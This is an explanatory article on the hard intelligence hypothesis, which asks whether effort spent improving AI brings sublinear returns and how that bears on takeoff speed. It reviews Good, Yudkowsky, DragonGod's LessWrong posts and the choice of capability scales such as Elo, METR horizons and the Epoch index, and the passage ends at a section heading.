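# The hard intelligence hypothesis and the speed of AI self-improvement

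## The claim that intelligence is hard to improve

The hard intelligence hypothesis is the claim that resources spent on making an artificial intelligence (AI) system more intelligent bring sublinear returns. Returns are sublinear when doubling the input less than doubles the output, as when a laboratory spends twice as much on research and gets a system only one and a half times as capable. The hypothesis matters mainly for what happens once AI systems build better AI systems. That process might speed up as better systems make further improvements, or each round might bring a smaller improvement than the one before.

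Many different curves are sublinear. Suppose one unit of effort produces a system with 10 units of capability, and the effort then doubles four times.

| Total effort | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superlinear (effort to the power 1.5) | 10 | 28 | 80 | 226 | 640 |
| Linear | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Sublinear, square root | 10 | 14 | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| Sublinear, logarithmic (each doubling adds 1) | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
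| Sublinear, with a ceiling at 20 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 |

Capability has a ceiling only in the bottom row. On the square-root and logarithmic curves it eventually passes any given level, so a person can accept the hypothesis and still expect machines far more intelligent than people. Reaching 20 units takes 4 times as much total effort as reaching 10 on the square-root curve, and 1,024 times as much on the logarithmic one.

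Economists measure the steepness of such a curve by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. Returns are sublinear wherever the elasticity stays below 1. The linear curve has an elasticity of 1. The square-root curve has an elasticity of 0.5, because one per cent more effort raises capability by about half a per cent from any starting point. On the logarithmic curve, the elasticity falls steadily from about 0.14 at the left of the table to about 0.10 at the right.

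### Good's intelligence explosion

These curves matter because of an argument that is much older than the hypothesis. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

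The explosion depends on the process repeating, though Good did not spell this out. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) makes the repetition explicit: one AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its maker at intellectual work, including AI research. Ord calls this recursive self-improvement. He uses the term broadly, to include both systems that edit their own files and systems that build new ones from scratch, whether people still do nearly all the research or none of it. The term also covers processes that fizzle out, so recursive self-improvement can be under way without leading to an explosion. In Ord's sense, it has already begun in a small way, since researchers have used AI to find better training algorithms, speed up matrix multiplication and write code for new AI systems.

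Good's reasoning supports the conclusion that the machines would keep improving, but it doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how much work it would take. Even if every machine can design a better one, the gains could shrink or grow. A series of machines at 100, 110, 115 and 117.5 units, with each gain half the last, improves forever but never passes 120. If each gain is instead double the last, the series runs 100, 110, 130, 170 and passes any fixed level within a modest number of steps.

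The difference depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. A more intelligent system is a better researcher, which should make the next improvement easier to find. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones may require more work or insight. Good's argument includes the first effect but not the second, so "unquestionably" is too strong without some view of their relative size.

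Good came close to the subject once. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that, if people could build such a machine at all, they could get an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no argument for this guess about returns, which is generous because it assumes that doubling the spending is enough to go from an ordinary person's intelligence to something far beyond the cleverest person's.

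### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Nearly fifty years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). These returns are the further cognitive labour a system gains by putting its labour into larger or faster computers or into better designs for minds. Yudkowsky had long argued that an intelligence explosion was likely, but he presented the size of these returns as an open problem. He also quoted the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", according to which, among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields a matching increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Good's explosion requires something like this to hold over many rounds of design.

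Yudkowsky used the example of a nuclear pile to show why the answer matters, since a small difference in returns can lead to very different outcomes. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first man-made critical reaction, at Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006, which was enough to double the neutron level every two minutes. Yudkowsky did not mean that minds otherwise behave like uranium. He pointed out one large difference, which is that an intelligent agent will look for ways around whatever is holding it back, while a pile does not look for ways around a control rod.

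He then laid out three positions. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. The argument for it is that most interesting computing tasks need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so that an amount of cognitive work *w* brings a return of only log(*w*). Reinvesting the return hardly helps. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908; adding that to the original 1,000 and taking the logarithm again gives 6.915, and further rounds do not change the third decimal. (The system in this calculation puts in its 1,000 units only once. If new work keeps arriving, the sum comes out differently.)

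In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. Its supporters argue from the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades as intelligent people reinvested their discoveries. They expect growth to become gradually faster when machines do some of this work, but little else to change. In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1. Its defenders reply that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger brains or faster neurons, so human economic history is a poor guide to a system that can. They also argue that human evolution did not need exponentially more time for each large gain in mental ability.

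None of the three arguments is conclusive, because each models AI research on a different process: search problems in computer science, the human economy, or evolution. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve of returns so that others could check it against history.

### The hypothesis on LessWrong

In 2022 DragonGod, a pseudonymous student of theoretical computer science, named the sceptical position the "hard intelligence hypothesis" in a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. DragonGod's working definition was that returns on intelligence scale sublinearly with the resources used to increase it. Those resources include computing power, data, time and intelligence itself, since a system can use its own intelligence to design a better system. The post focused on this last case. The "hardness" of intelligence with respect to a resource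 is how far the curve for that resource falls below a straight line.

The argument models self-improvement as a line of agents, each of which builds the next. A0, the first agent intelligent enough to design a successor, is assigned an intelligence of 100 units. It builds A1, which is more intelligent and so better at building agents. A1 builds A2, and so on until the line nears whatever limits intelligence has, which may lie far beyond the human range. An agent that rewrites itself counts as building a successor. The units are supposed to be additive, so the step from 100 to 150 is as large as the step from 200 to 250. We don't have such a scale, which is a separate problem.

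The post challenged a belief about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI that is far more capable. DragonGod later defined a fast takeoff, or "foom" in the forum's slang, as one lasting between hours and a few weeks, too short for people to react. According to the post, those who expected a fast takeoff assumed that later improvements are easier, so that A5 has less difficulty making A6 than A2 had making A3. Difficulty here means the computing power, time and data required, possibly as a share of all the resources available to the agent. If the assumption holds, the time between generations shrinks or the gains grow. For example, A3 might need six months to produce A4, and A7 only one month to produce A8.

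DragonGod suspected that the truth was the reverse, and drew these consequences from the hypothesis:

- Later generations take longer. The step from A3 to A4 might take one month and the step from A7 to A8 six.
- The gains narrow, say from 50 units at the earlier step to 20 at the later one.
- Takeoff is slow. Going from human level to superhuman takes longer than the climb from nearly human to human did.

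On this view, vastly superhuman agents still arrive, but late. The post also drew a stronger conclusion, that if intelligence is hard enough to improve, a fast takeoff is infeasible by any route because every resource brings sublinear returns. Whether these conclusions follow depends on which returns are sublinear, which the definition does not specify precisely.

DragonGod believed there was a good deal of evidence for the hypothesis but deliberately left it out of the post, and called the hypothesis a strong intuition that could not be proved. DragonGod ended by asking those who predict foom to show that, over some range that matters, the gain from parent to successor rises more than in proportion to the parent's intelligence. One reader replied with the opposite intuition, arguing that people get tired, bored and distracted, and lose much of their effort to coordinating with one another.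 An AI system without these handicaps, running many searches at once, might get far past human level on easy changes alone. Both intuitions may be right, since a sublinear curve can be steep at the start, and the easy early gains might already carry a system past the human range.

Whether returns are sublinear has to be settled by measurement. What would follow if they were is a separate question, which can be answered by calculation whether or not anyone believes the premise. Someone who proves that sublinear returns lead to a slow takeoff has therefore not yet shown that takeoff will be slow. A researcher who measures sublinear returns in some branch of AI still needs the calculation before drawing any conclusion about speed.

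### The attempt to formalise it

DragonGod next tried to make this account exact in a draft that used new notation and took its subject, returns on cognitive reinvestment, from Yudkowsky. The main change was to give every generation the same fixed length, whereas in the first post a generation lasted as long as the work took. In the draft, an agent's successor is the most capable agent it can create within that time using all its resources. The difficulty of improving intelligence therefore affects only how much capability increases from one generation to the next.

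If generations have a fixed length, an agent may reach the end of one without having built a better agent. In the draft, the agent then succeeded itself, kept whatever resources it had gathered, and continued the same work in the next generation. If a generation lasts six months and an improvement takes fifteen, capability stays flat for two generations and jumps in the third.

DragonGod wanted an upper bound on the returns, hoping it could serve as a safety guarantee, because if improvement is slow even in the most favourable case, it will be slower in the real one. This explains the otherwise odd assumption that every agent shares its builder's aims. Agents can then put all their offspring to work on the next design, which is the best possible condition for improvement. Unlike Yudkowsky, DragonGod left out gains from extra computing power and counted only better algorithms and architectures.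 A slow result would therefore have bounded only part of what could drive a takeoff.

The draft stopped before it reached any result. One reader said there was nothing to engage with, because the draft contained only set-up and definitions. Every formalisation simplifies, the reader argued, so objecting would be worthwhile only once the definitions led to a conclusion that somebody disputed. Another reader doubted that there was a single curve to find. Computers can simulate chess, so more computing power produces better play, but nobody can simulate human biology well enough to cure diseases that way, and progress there depends on laboratory experiments. This second objection is more serious, because a longer draft would not have answered it. DragonGod replied that theory had to come first for experiments to be meaningful, and added two ideas for experiments. One was to estimate the returns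 from the history of machine learning. The other was to give agents well below human level a description of their own design, let them propose variations, train and test the best candidates, and repeat this over many generations.

The draft was the first part of a planned series. DragonGod later disowned the approach, calling it a terrible framework built on the wrong idea, the family line of agents, and made rigorous too early to be useful. In an April 2023 post about deep learning, DragonGod still expected sublinear returns and thought that the cost of training each new system would hold back any feedback loop. But the claim about speed was weaker than in 2022. The hypothesis did not rule out a fast takeoff, because intelligence could still rise quickly if the supply of computing power grew quickly enough.

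## Choosing a measure of intelligence

Determining whether returns are sublinear requires a scale for intelligence on which it makes sense to call one system twice as intelligent as another. DragonGod's first post assumed such a scale, with a linear, additive unit.

Ranking systems by intelligence doesn't show how far apart they are. To compare the sizes of two improvements, we need a unit that stands for the same amount everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. To say that one system is twice as intelligent as another, we also need a zero that means no intelligence at all. Unlike the Kelvin scale, the Celsius scale doesn't put its zero at absolute zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

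Whether returns are sublinear or superlinear can depend entirely on where the scale's zero is. Suppose a laboratory doubles its spending and its system's capability rises from 100 units to 150. Capability has less than doubled, so returns are sublinear. If the zero is moved up by 60 units, the same scores become 40 and 90. Capability has now more than doubled, so returns are superlinear.

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no true zero, or even a constant unit. Using a test score means inferring the skill that the test measures, then inferring from that skill the ability people care about. Loose links between score, skill and ability are enough to rank two systems, but comparing the sizes of gaps requires links that hold almost like laws. Running has such links, so someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional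 sprinter. Football lacks them, because the best players are ahead by orders of magnitude in championships or lifetime earnings, yet Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster or kick ten times harder than an ordinary professional.

The same objection came up on LessWrong when one reader asked whether AI would be much less of a threat if it levelled off at ten times average human intelligence. Another replied that intelligence has no natural units, so "ten times" was meaningless. The first reader pointed to the "10x engineer", a programmer who gets ten times as much done. But "10x" there refers to the value of the programmer's work to a company, which is a different quantity from intelligence.

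### Chess on two scales

The same chess results can be expressed on two exact scales. The Bradley-Terry model gives each player a strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths is the odds that one beats the other. A player of strength 3 wins three games for every one lost to a player of strength 1. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, with constants chosen so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Adding a fixed number of Elo points therefore multiplies the strength by a fixed factor.

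Chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from an Elo rating of 1300 to 2800, the level of a world champion, according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*. Had the climb been perfectly steady, it would have looked like this:

| Years | Elo rating | Strength (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1300 | 1 |
| 10 | 1675 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 2050 | 75 |
| 30 | 2425 | 649 |
| 40 | 2800 | 5,623 |

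Chess programs' Elo ratings rose by the same amount every decade. When progress is measured by strength instead, the programs improved by 24 per cent a year, and about 99 per cent of the total gain came in the second half of the period. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that papers that call progress in chess merely linear could as accurately have called it exponential.

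The choice of scale also affects whether returns diminish or increase. Suppose every doubling of research effort adds 200 Elo points, so that 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of effort produce programs rated 2000, 2200, 2400 and 2600. Returns diminish in Elo, because the second unit of effort adds 200 points, the next two add 100 each, and the next four add 50 each. If strength is measured by the odds of beating the first program, the same programs have strengths of 1, 3.2, 10 and 32. Returns then increase, because the second unit adds 2.2, the next two add 3.4 each, and the next four add 5.4 each. A lead of about 120 Elo points means odds of two to one, so if each doubling of effort adds about 120 points, strength grows in proportion to effort. If each doubling adds more than that, strength grows faster than effort, even though Elo grows only logarithmically.

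Strength is more plausibly a proper scale. Lewis notes that it has a true zero, the player who loses to everyone, and that doubling it doubles a player's odds against any opponent. But odds of winning may not be quite what people mean by being good at chess. The best programs would never lose to a human, no matter how many games they played, so their odds of winning are infinite. Lewis is reluctant to call them infinitely better, because they win more by never making a clear mistake than by finding superhuman moves.

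### The candidates

Most areas of AI have no measure as clear as winning and losing, so researchers choose among several imperfect ones. The simplest is accuracy, the share of test questions that a system gets right. Anyone can check it, and it has a zero and a unit, but what earns a zero depends on how hard the test is. Two systems of very different ability can both score zero on a hard enough test, or 100 per cent on an easy enough one. Equal gains in score also need not matter equally. An autopilot may be useless until it has eliminated the last fraction of a per cent of its errors, whereas a system that made scientific breakthroughs on 1 per cent of its attempts would already be transformative.

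We can extend Elo ratings to tests by treating each question as an opponent. Someone who answers six out of ten questions correctly on a mathematics test has odds of 3 to 2 of beating a question, and someone who answers four correctly has odds of 2 to 3. By this measure the first person is 2.25 times as strong as the second, while the ratio of their raw scores is 1.5. Neither figure measures how much better the first person is at mathematics. According to Lewis, Elo works in games because being good at a game is nearly the same as winning it, which is true of few other activities.

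A third candidate is the task time horizon, used by the evaluation organisation METR. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Hours have a real zero, and a reader can picture a two-hour task more easily than a score of 140. But a system that handles tasks twice as long isn't obviously twice as capable. Lewis argues that the measured horizon is roughly an exponential function of the total score on METR's tasks. He points out that if capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, would be larger than all the progress before it.

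The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described the method behind it, which they applied to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, and easy benchmarks can measure early models while hard ones measure recent models.

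The fit does not determine the zero or the size of the unit, so researchers have to choose them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, a ratio of 1.15. In the earlier fit by Ho and colleagues, the figures were 1.81 (for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 2.65, a ratio of 1.46. Neither ratio is meaningful, because each depends on the chosen zero. The zero and unit are also arbitrary in an index for computer science research in *FrontierCS 2* (2026). It sets the score of the model Kimi K2.7 to 0 and counts ten points for each unit of log-odds, so a gain of ten points multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. If the reference were a weaker model, every score would be higher.

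Differences on the Epoch index are easier to defend. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a ten-point gain should in theory be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that this equality comes from the method's assumption that every benchmark follows an S-shaped curve of the same form. Without that assumption, the scores only rank the models. He concedes that another plausible curve would change small details but leave the overall trend much the same. He worries more that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in the apparent speed of progress may come partly from the benchmarks.

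Even if the index has a constant unit, other quantities need not rise in proportion to it. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, and that a model's time horizon was roughly an exponential function of its capability. Each year's rise therefore multiplied the horizon by 7.6. Progress looks steady on a graph of the index and explosive on a graph of time horizons, though both graphs cover largely the same models over the same years.

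The last candidate, algorithmic efficiency, avoids the question of how to score intelligence. It is the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power yields, so it doubles when the same work needs half the computing power. Many recent models of recursive self-improvement use it because its ratios are meaningful. But doing more work isn't the same as being more intelligent. One LessWrong reader argued that returns must be linear because two robots are twice as smart as one. Another answered that Garry Kasparov had beaten a whole world team at chess. The first reader then said that twice the money trivially buys twice as many thoughts at an IQ of 150, but probably not a robot with an IQ of 300.

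Ord therefore calls growth in efficiency a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks it may still be a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence whenever that was more productive. Efficiency is the best of the five measures for calculating returns, because doubling it has a definite meaning. The result applies only to efficiency, and extending it to intelligence requires a further argument.

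### What a change of scale leaves alone

Some conclusions do not depend on the scale. A capability measure might reach 10 a tenth of a year before some date, 100 a hundredth of a year before it, 1,000 a thousandth of a year before it, and so on. It would pass every finite level before that date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Its base-10 logarithm would reach 1, 2, 3 and so on at the same moments. The logarithm would grow much more slowly, but it would also pass every finite level before that date, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

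Ord generalises this by calling two measures similar when unlimited growth in either one implies unlimited growth in the other. He shows that switching between similar measures never changes whether or when a singularity occurs, though it can change whether growth is exponential or whether returns are sublinear. This is awkward for the hard intelligence hypothesis because its definition depends on the choice of measure, while a singularity, the most extreme outcome it might rule out, mostly does not.

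Even this agreement fails when one measure has a maximum and the other does not. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures, the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. They could equally use the percentage of tasks the system gets right.

| Tasks right | Gain in percentage points | Tasks per failure | Longest chain with at least a 90% chance of no error |
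|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 10 | 1 step |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 1,000 | 105 steps |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 10,000 | 1,053 steps |

If the number of tasks per failure goes to infinity on some date, the percentage right reaches 100 on that date. Perfect reliability may be rare, but it isn't paradoxical. Ord compares this infinity to the one at the edge of a black hole in the equations of 1916, which physicists later traced to the choice of coordinates. METR's time horizon could mislead in a similar way. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kind of tasks METR sets, however long, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples or at having original ideas. Efficiency could too, because a system with unlimited computing power might still do badly at work whose quality nobody can score by a clear rule, since much recent training depends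 on such scoring.

### What intelligence costs and what it achieves

The last column of the table comes from another LessWrong exchange. A sceptic about fast takeoff observed that accuracies of 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75 per cent are equal steps in that each halves the errors, but that the gains in accuracy shrink from 25 points to 12.5 to 6.25. The sceptic added that the gains grow along the series 6.25, 12.5, 25 and 50 per cent, where each step doubles the chance of being right. A reader replied that accuracy was the wrong measure, because if an error at any step ruins a plan, raising the accuracy at each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent allows a plan ten times as long with the same chance of success.

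The reply assumes that errors are independent and that nobody can correct them. Another reader doubted that this describes ordinary life. Someone who picks up the wrong object from a desk puts it down and picks up the right one. About 6 per cent of the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, are wrong. Where mistakes are easy to fix, the last few nines of accuracy bring much less than the table suggests.

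Other readers said that a more intelligent system would benefit mainly from tackling new questions. Its accuracy might rise from 0.1 to 10 per cent on a hard question while rising only from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent on an easier one. The sceptic accepted that such gains could be large but wanted evidence that they continue at the same rate. In the cases the sceptic had worked through, such as placing bets and selling insurance, each additional nine of accuracy earned much less than the one before. Nobody had shown, either, that better prediction in one field brings better prediction in others.

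Everyone in this exchange was arguing about what a more accurate system can do, and no one asked how much work it takes to make a system more accurate. The hard intelligence hypothesis is about the return on that work, or the return on investment in intelligence. The return from using intelligence is a separate curve, and either one can be steep while the other is flat.

AI Impacts similarly distinguishes performance from the effort needed to build a machine that achieves it. Some people argue that AI will pass quickly from the level of a dull person to Einstein's because all human brains have nearly the same design. AI Impacts replies that breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but this doesn't show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. The brains of dead people also closely resemble those of living people, but that doesn't make it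 easy to turn a dead brain into a living one.

Both curves apply to an AI system that improves itself, because effort raises its intelligence and it then uses that intelligence for research. Suppose intelligence grows as the square root of effort, and research output as the cube of intelligence. Four times the effort then brings twice the intelligence and eight times the research, so returns to effort are sublinear for intelligence but superlinear for the whole process. If we square every intelligence score, four times the effort brings four times the intelligence. The first curve becomes linear and the second less steep, but research output is still eight times as large. Measuring research output directly against effort therefore avoids the choice of an intelligence scale, though it requires a sound unit for research.

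In 2026 several writers made a different argument that intelligence levels off. They said that the data for some tasks contain only so much information, which limits even a perfect reasoner. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect trained people to be near the limit already at forecasting elections and similar events, because chance determines much of the outcome. In chaotic systems, small measurement errors grow so fast that each further stretch of accurate prediction is far harder to achieve than the last, even when more data are available. Mathematics and programming are different because a system can reason from known facts to new results and check them, and AI has advanced fastest in these fields.

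This argument concerns the return from using intelligence. It would hold even if doubling a system's intelligence took no effort, and it doesn't estimate how hard doubling would be. It applies to self-improvement only to the extent that AI research is more like forecasting an election than writing a program. François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, made a stronger claim in March 2026. He regards intelligence as a ratio that measures how well a system converts information into skill, and he says this ratio has a maximum. Improving it would then be like making a ball rounder, with less and less left to gain. If he is right, investment in intelligence must eventually bring diminishing returns on his scale, but we still wouldn't know how much work it takes to get near the maximum. He also treats speed and memory as separate advantages of machines. A laboratory could keep increasing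 both, and run more copies, after the ratio had stopped improving.

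## Saying which returns are sublinear

Even if everyone agreed on a measure of intelligence, "sublinear returns" could still mean at least three different things:

- Total returns are sublinear if capability rises less than in proportion to all the resources spent on it so far.
- Gains are sublinear if the amount of capability a system can add in a fixed time rises less than in proportion to the capability it already has.
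- Gains shrink if that amount falls as capability rises.

The post that named the hypothesis defines it in terms of total returns. Later in the post, DragonGod expects a graph of the successor's gain against the parent's intelligence to be sublinear. But the consequences DragonGod draws, such as a gain of 50 units at one step and only 20 at a later one, require the gains to shrink.

### Sublinear gains can still widen

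A hypothetical system starts at 100 units of capability and improves itself once a year. Under a square-root rule, each year's gain is 5 times the square root of its capability. Under a reciprocal rule, the gain is 5,000 divided by its capability.

| Year | Capability (square-root rule) | Gain | Growth | Capability (reciprocal rule) | Gain | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
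| 2 | 150 | 61 | 41% | 150 | 33 | 22% |
| 3 | 211 | 73 | 34% | 183 | 27 | 15% |
| 4 | 284 | 84 | 30% | 211 | 24 | 11% |
| 5 | 368 | 96 | 26% | 234 | 21 | 9% |

Doubling a system's capability multiplies its yearly gain by about 1.4 under the square-root rule and halves it under the reciprocal rule, so gains are sublinear under both. Only the reciprocal rule matches the post's description, because under the square-root rule the gains grow every year and only the percentage growth falls.

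The post also predicts that later generations will take longer. Whether they do depends on what counts as a step. Suppose improvements arrive continuously at these yearly rates. Under the square-root rule, equal steps get quicker, taking 20 months from 100 to 200 units, 15 months from 200 to 300 and 13 months from 300 to 400. Doublings get slower, taking 20 months from 100 to 200, 28 months from 200 to 400 and 40 months from 400 to 800. Under the reciprocal rule, both get slower, with the same equal steps taking 3, 5 and 7 years and the same doublings taking 3, 12 and 48 years.

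DragonGod's scale is additive, so it is natural to count equal steps, and these take longer and longer only if gains shrink. If we count doublings instead, sublinear gains alone support the prediction of longer waits, but not the prediction that the gains themselves narrow.

Both rules have the form gain = *kA*^*p*, where *A* is capability, *k* is a constant and *p* is the growth exponent. Gains are sublinear when *p* is below 1, and they shrink as capability rises when *p* is below 0. In the example, *p* is 0.5 for the square-root rule and −1 for the reciprocal rule. According to a table of growth rates in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, if improvements arrive continuously, capability eventually grows as the square of time under the square-root rule and as the square root of time under the reciprocal rule. When *p* is between 0 and 1, capability grows faster than linearly but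 slower than exponentially.

Economists' vocabulary can hide this difference. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes all growth with an exponent below 1 as "fizzling out". Percentage growth does slow in all these cases, but the term covers systems whose yearly gains keep rising as well as those whose gains shrink.

### Effort per round

When total returns to effort are sublinear, the gains from round to round can still grow, because each gain also depends on how much effort that round adds. Suppose capability is 10 times the square root of total effort. Starting from one unit of effort and adding one more each round gives capabilities of 10, 14.1, 17.3 and 20, so the gains shrink from 4.1 to 3.2 to 2.7. If total effort instead doubles each round, capability goes from 10 to 14.1, 20 and 28.3, and the gains grow from 4.1 to 5.9 to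 8.3.

DragonGod's graph holds effort constant, and on that assumption the square-root curve produces shrinking gains. But the definition counts intelligence as one of the resources, so a more capable system puts more total effort into the next round, even with the same computers and the same number of months.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even while further improvements need more work, provided that the amount of work done per month rises fast enough. More researchers can work in parallel, and sharing methods and results saves them from repeating each other's work. To pass the paper's test for recursive self-improvement, each system in a line must help build a successor that can make a similar improvement with less work, or a bigger one with the same resources. If the computers and data stay the same every year, the system under the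 square-root rule passes because its gains keep growing, while the system under the reciprocal rule fails.

### What the next doubling costs

The shape of the curve determines how the effort needed to double capability changes as a system improves. On a power curve, capability is proportional to (total effort)^*a*, where *a* is the cumulative-returns exponent, and returns are sublinear if *a* is below 1. Every doubling of capability then multiplies total effort by 2^(1/*a*), whatever the system's current capability. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling takes vastly more effort than the last. On a curve with a ceiling, doublings may take little effort until they become impossible.

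The table gives the factor by which total effort must rise each time capability doubles, starting from 10 units of capability and one unit of effort.

| Curve | From 10 to 20 | From 20 to 40 | From 40 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, *a* = 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Power, *a* = 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Power, *a* = 0.25 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Logarithmic (each doubling of effort adds 1) | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1 trillion |
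| Ceiling at 50 (capability = 50 − 40/effort) | 1.3 | 3 | impossible |

In the table, the curve with a ceiling requires the least input for the first doubling and for the first two combined. An early measurement could therefore make returns look excellent shortly before they run out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that economists' standard models use power laws, which have no ceiling, and that this choice of formula is the only reason diminishing returns can never halt growth in those models.

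When capability has a ceiling, the gain per round may grow for a long time before it shrinks. In a common equation for growth that levels off, the gain per round is *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*), where *A* is capability and *K* is the ceiling. With *k* at 0.5 and *K* at 1,000, the gain is 45 units at a capability of 100, then 105 at 300, 125 at 500, 105 at 700 and 45 at 900. Gains are sublinear throughout but shrink only once capability passes 500. DragonGod assumed that the agents in the post were far from any upper limit, so such a ceiling can't explain their narrowing gains. A ceiling also need not be a limit on intelligence itself, because progress with silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data could level off well below what some other method would allow.

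In a later post, DragonGod made the stronger claim that marginal returns around and just above the human level diminish at a superlinear rate. A marginal return is the capability that one more unit of resources adds. On every curve in the table, marginal returns fall quickly at first and then more slowly. If they instead fell faster and faster, as in the series 50, 49, 47, 43, 35, 19, they would soon reach zero, and more resources would add nothing. Taken literally, the later claim implies that returns diminish more severely than they would on a logarithmic curve, or even under an ordinary ceiling, which a system approaches but never reaches.

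DragonGod's example, a series of accuracies in which each step halves the errors, doesn't go that far, because the gains shrink but never reach zero. DragonGod also argued that because people owe their dominance to intelligence, natural selection should have raised it until the benefits of more no longer outweighed the drawbacks. The limits in that argument are calories and the width of the birth canal, and the return is surviving offspring. Readers objected that computers don't face these limits. Steeply diminishing returns for brains would be weak evidence about the returns to computing power or research.

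### Money and research labour

Logarithmic returns are the oldest of these descriptions of research. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that scientific fields produced first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while their resources grew exponentially. In that pattern, each doubling of resources takes the same number of years and brings the same number of discoveries, so returns are logarithmic. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, reached the same curve from theory and proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas with many different problems.

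If nobody knows whether a problem will take a hundred hours or ten million, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of being the one that solves it. Cotton-Barratt argues that across a whole field of such problems, each doubling yields roughly the same amount of progress. He gives the example of new drugs in the United States, where approvals have risen roughly in a straight line over time while spending has grown exponentially, though he cautions that running out of easy opportunities may not fully explain this.

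The law holds only over a middle range. Returns can be better when a field is young and worse when it is nearly exhausted. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler of how the number of first-rate contributors to a field varies with the total number of contributors. The relation was logarithmic in mature fields and closer to a square root in new ones. It isn't clear whether AI research is a mature field or a new one, and the number of first-rate contributors is a rough measure of progress.

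Research can have logarithmic returns in discoveries but faster-growing returns in performance. Cotton-Barratt observes that improvements in efficiency multiply, so two breakthroughs that would each halve the cost of a product together cut it to a quarter. If every doubling of research effort brings one such breakthrough, the number of breakthroughs rises logarithmically, but efficiency doubles whenever effort doubles, which is a linear return. With two breakthroughs per doubling, efficiency quadruples, which is a superlinear return. With one breakthrough for every two doublings, efficiency grows as the square root of effort. He can therefore explain slow progress in drugs and fast progress in computer chips by the same law.

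The choice between a power function and a logarithm can decide a forecast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models how research effort raises the level of technology in the whole economy. With a power function and a cautious assumption about how fast AI research effort would grow, the model's measure of technology rises about fiftyfold in a decade. In another version, the growth rate of technology depends on the logarithm of effort. Multiplying effort by ten million then raises growth to 19.6 per cent a year, about 13 times the usual 1.5 per cent, but this version leaves out the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. When that tendency is included, the paper says a tenfold acceleration is no longer clear.

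### Training compute and data

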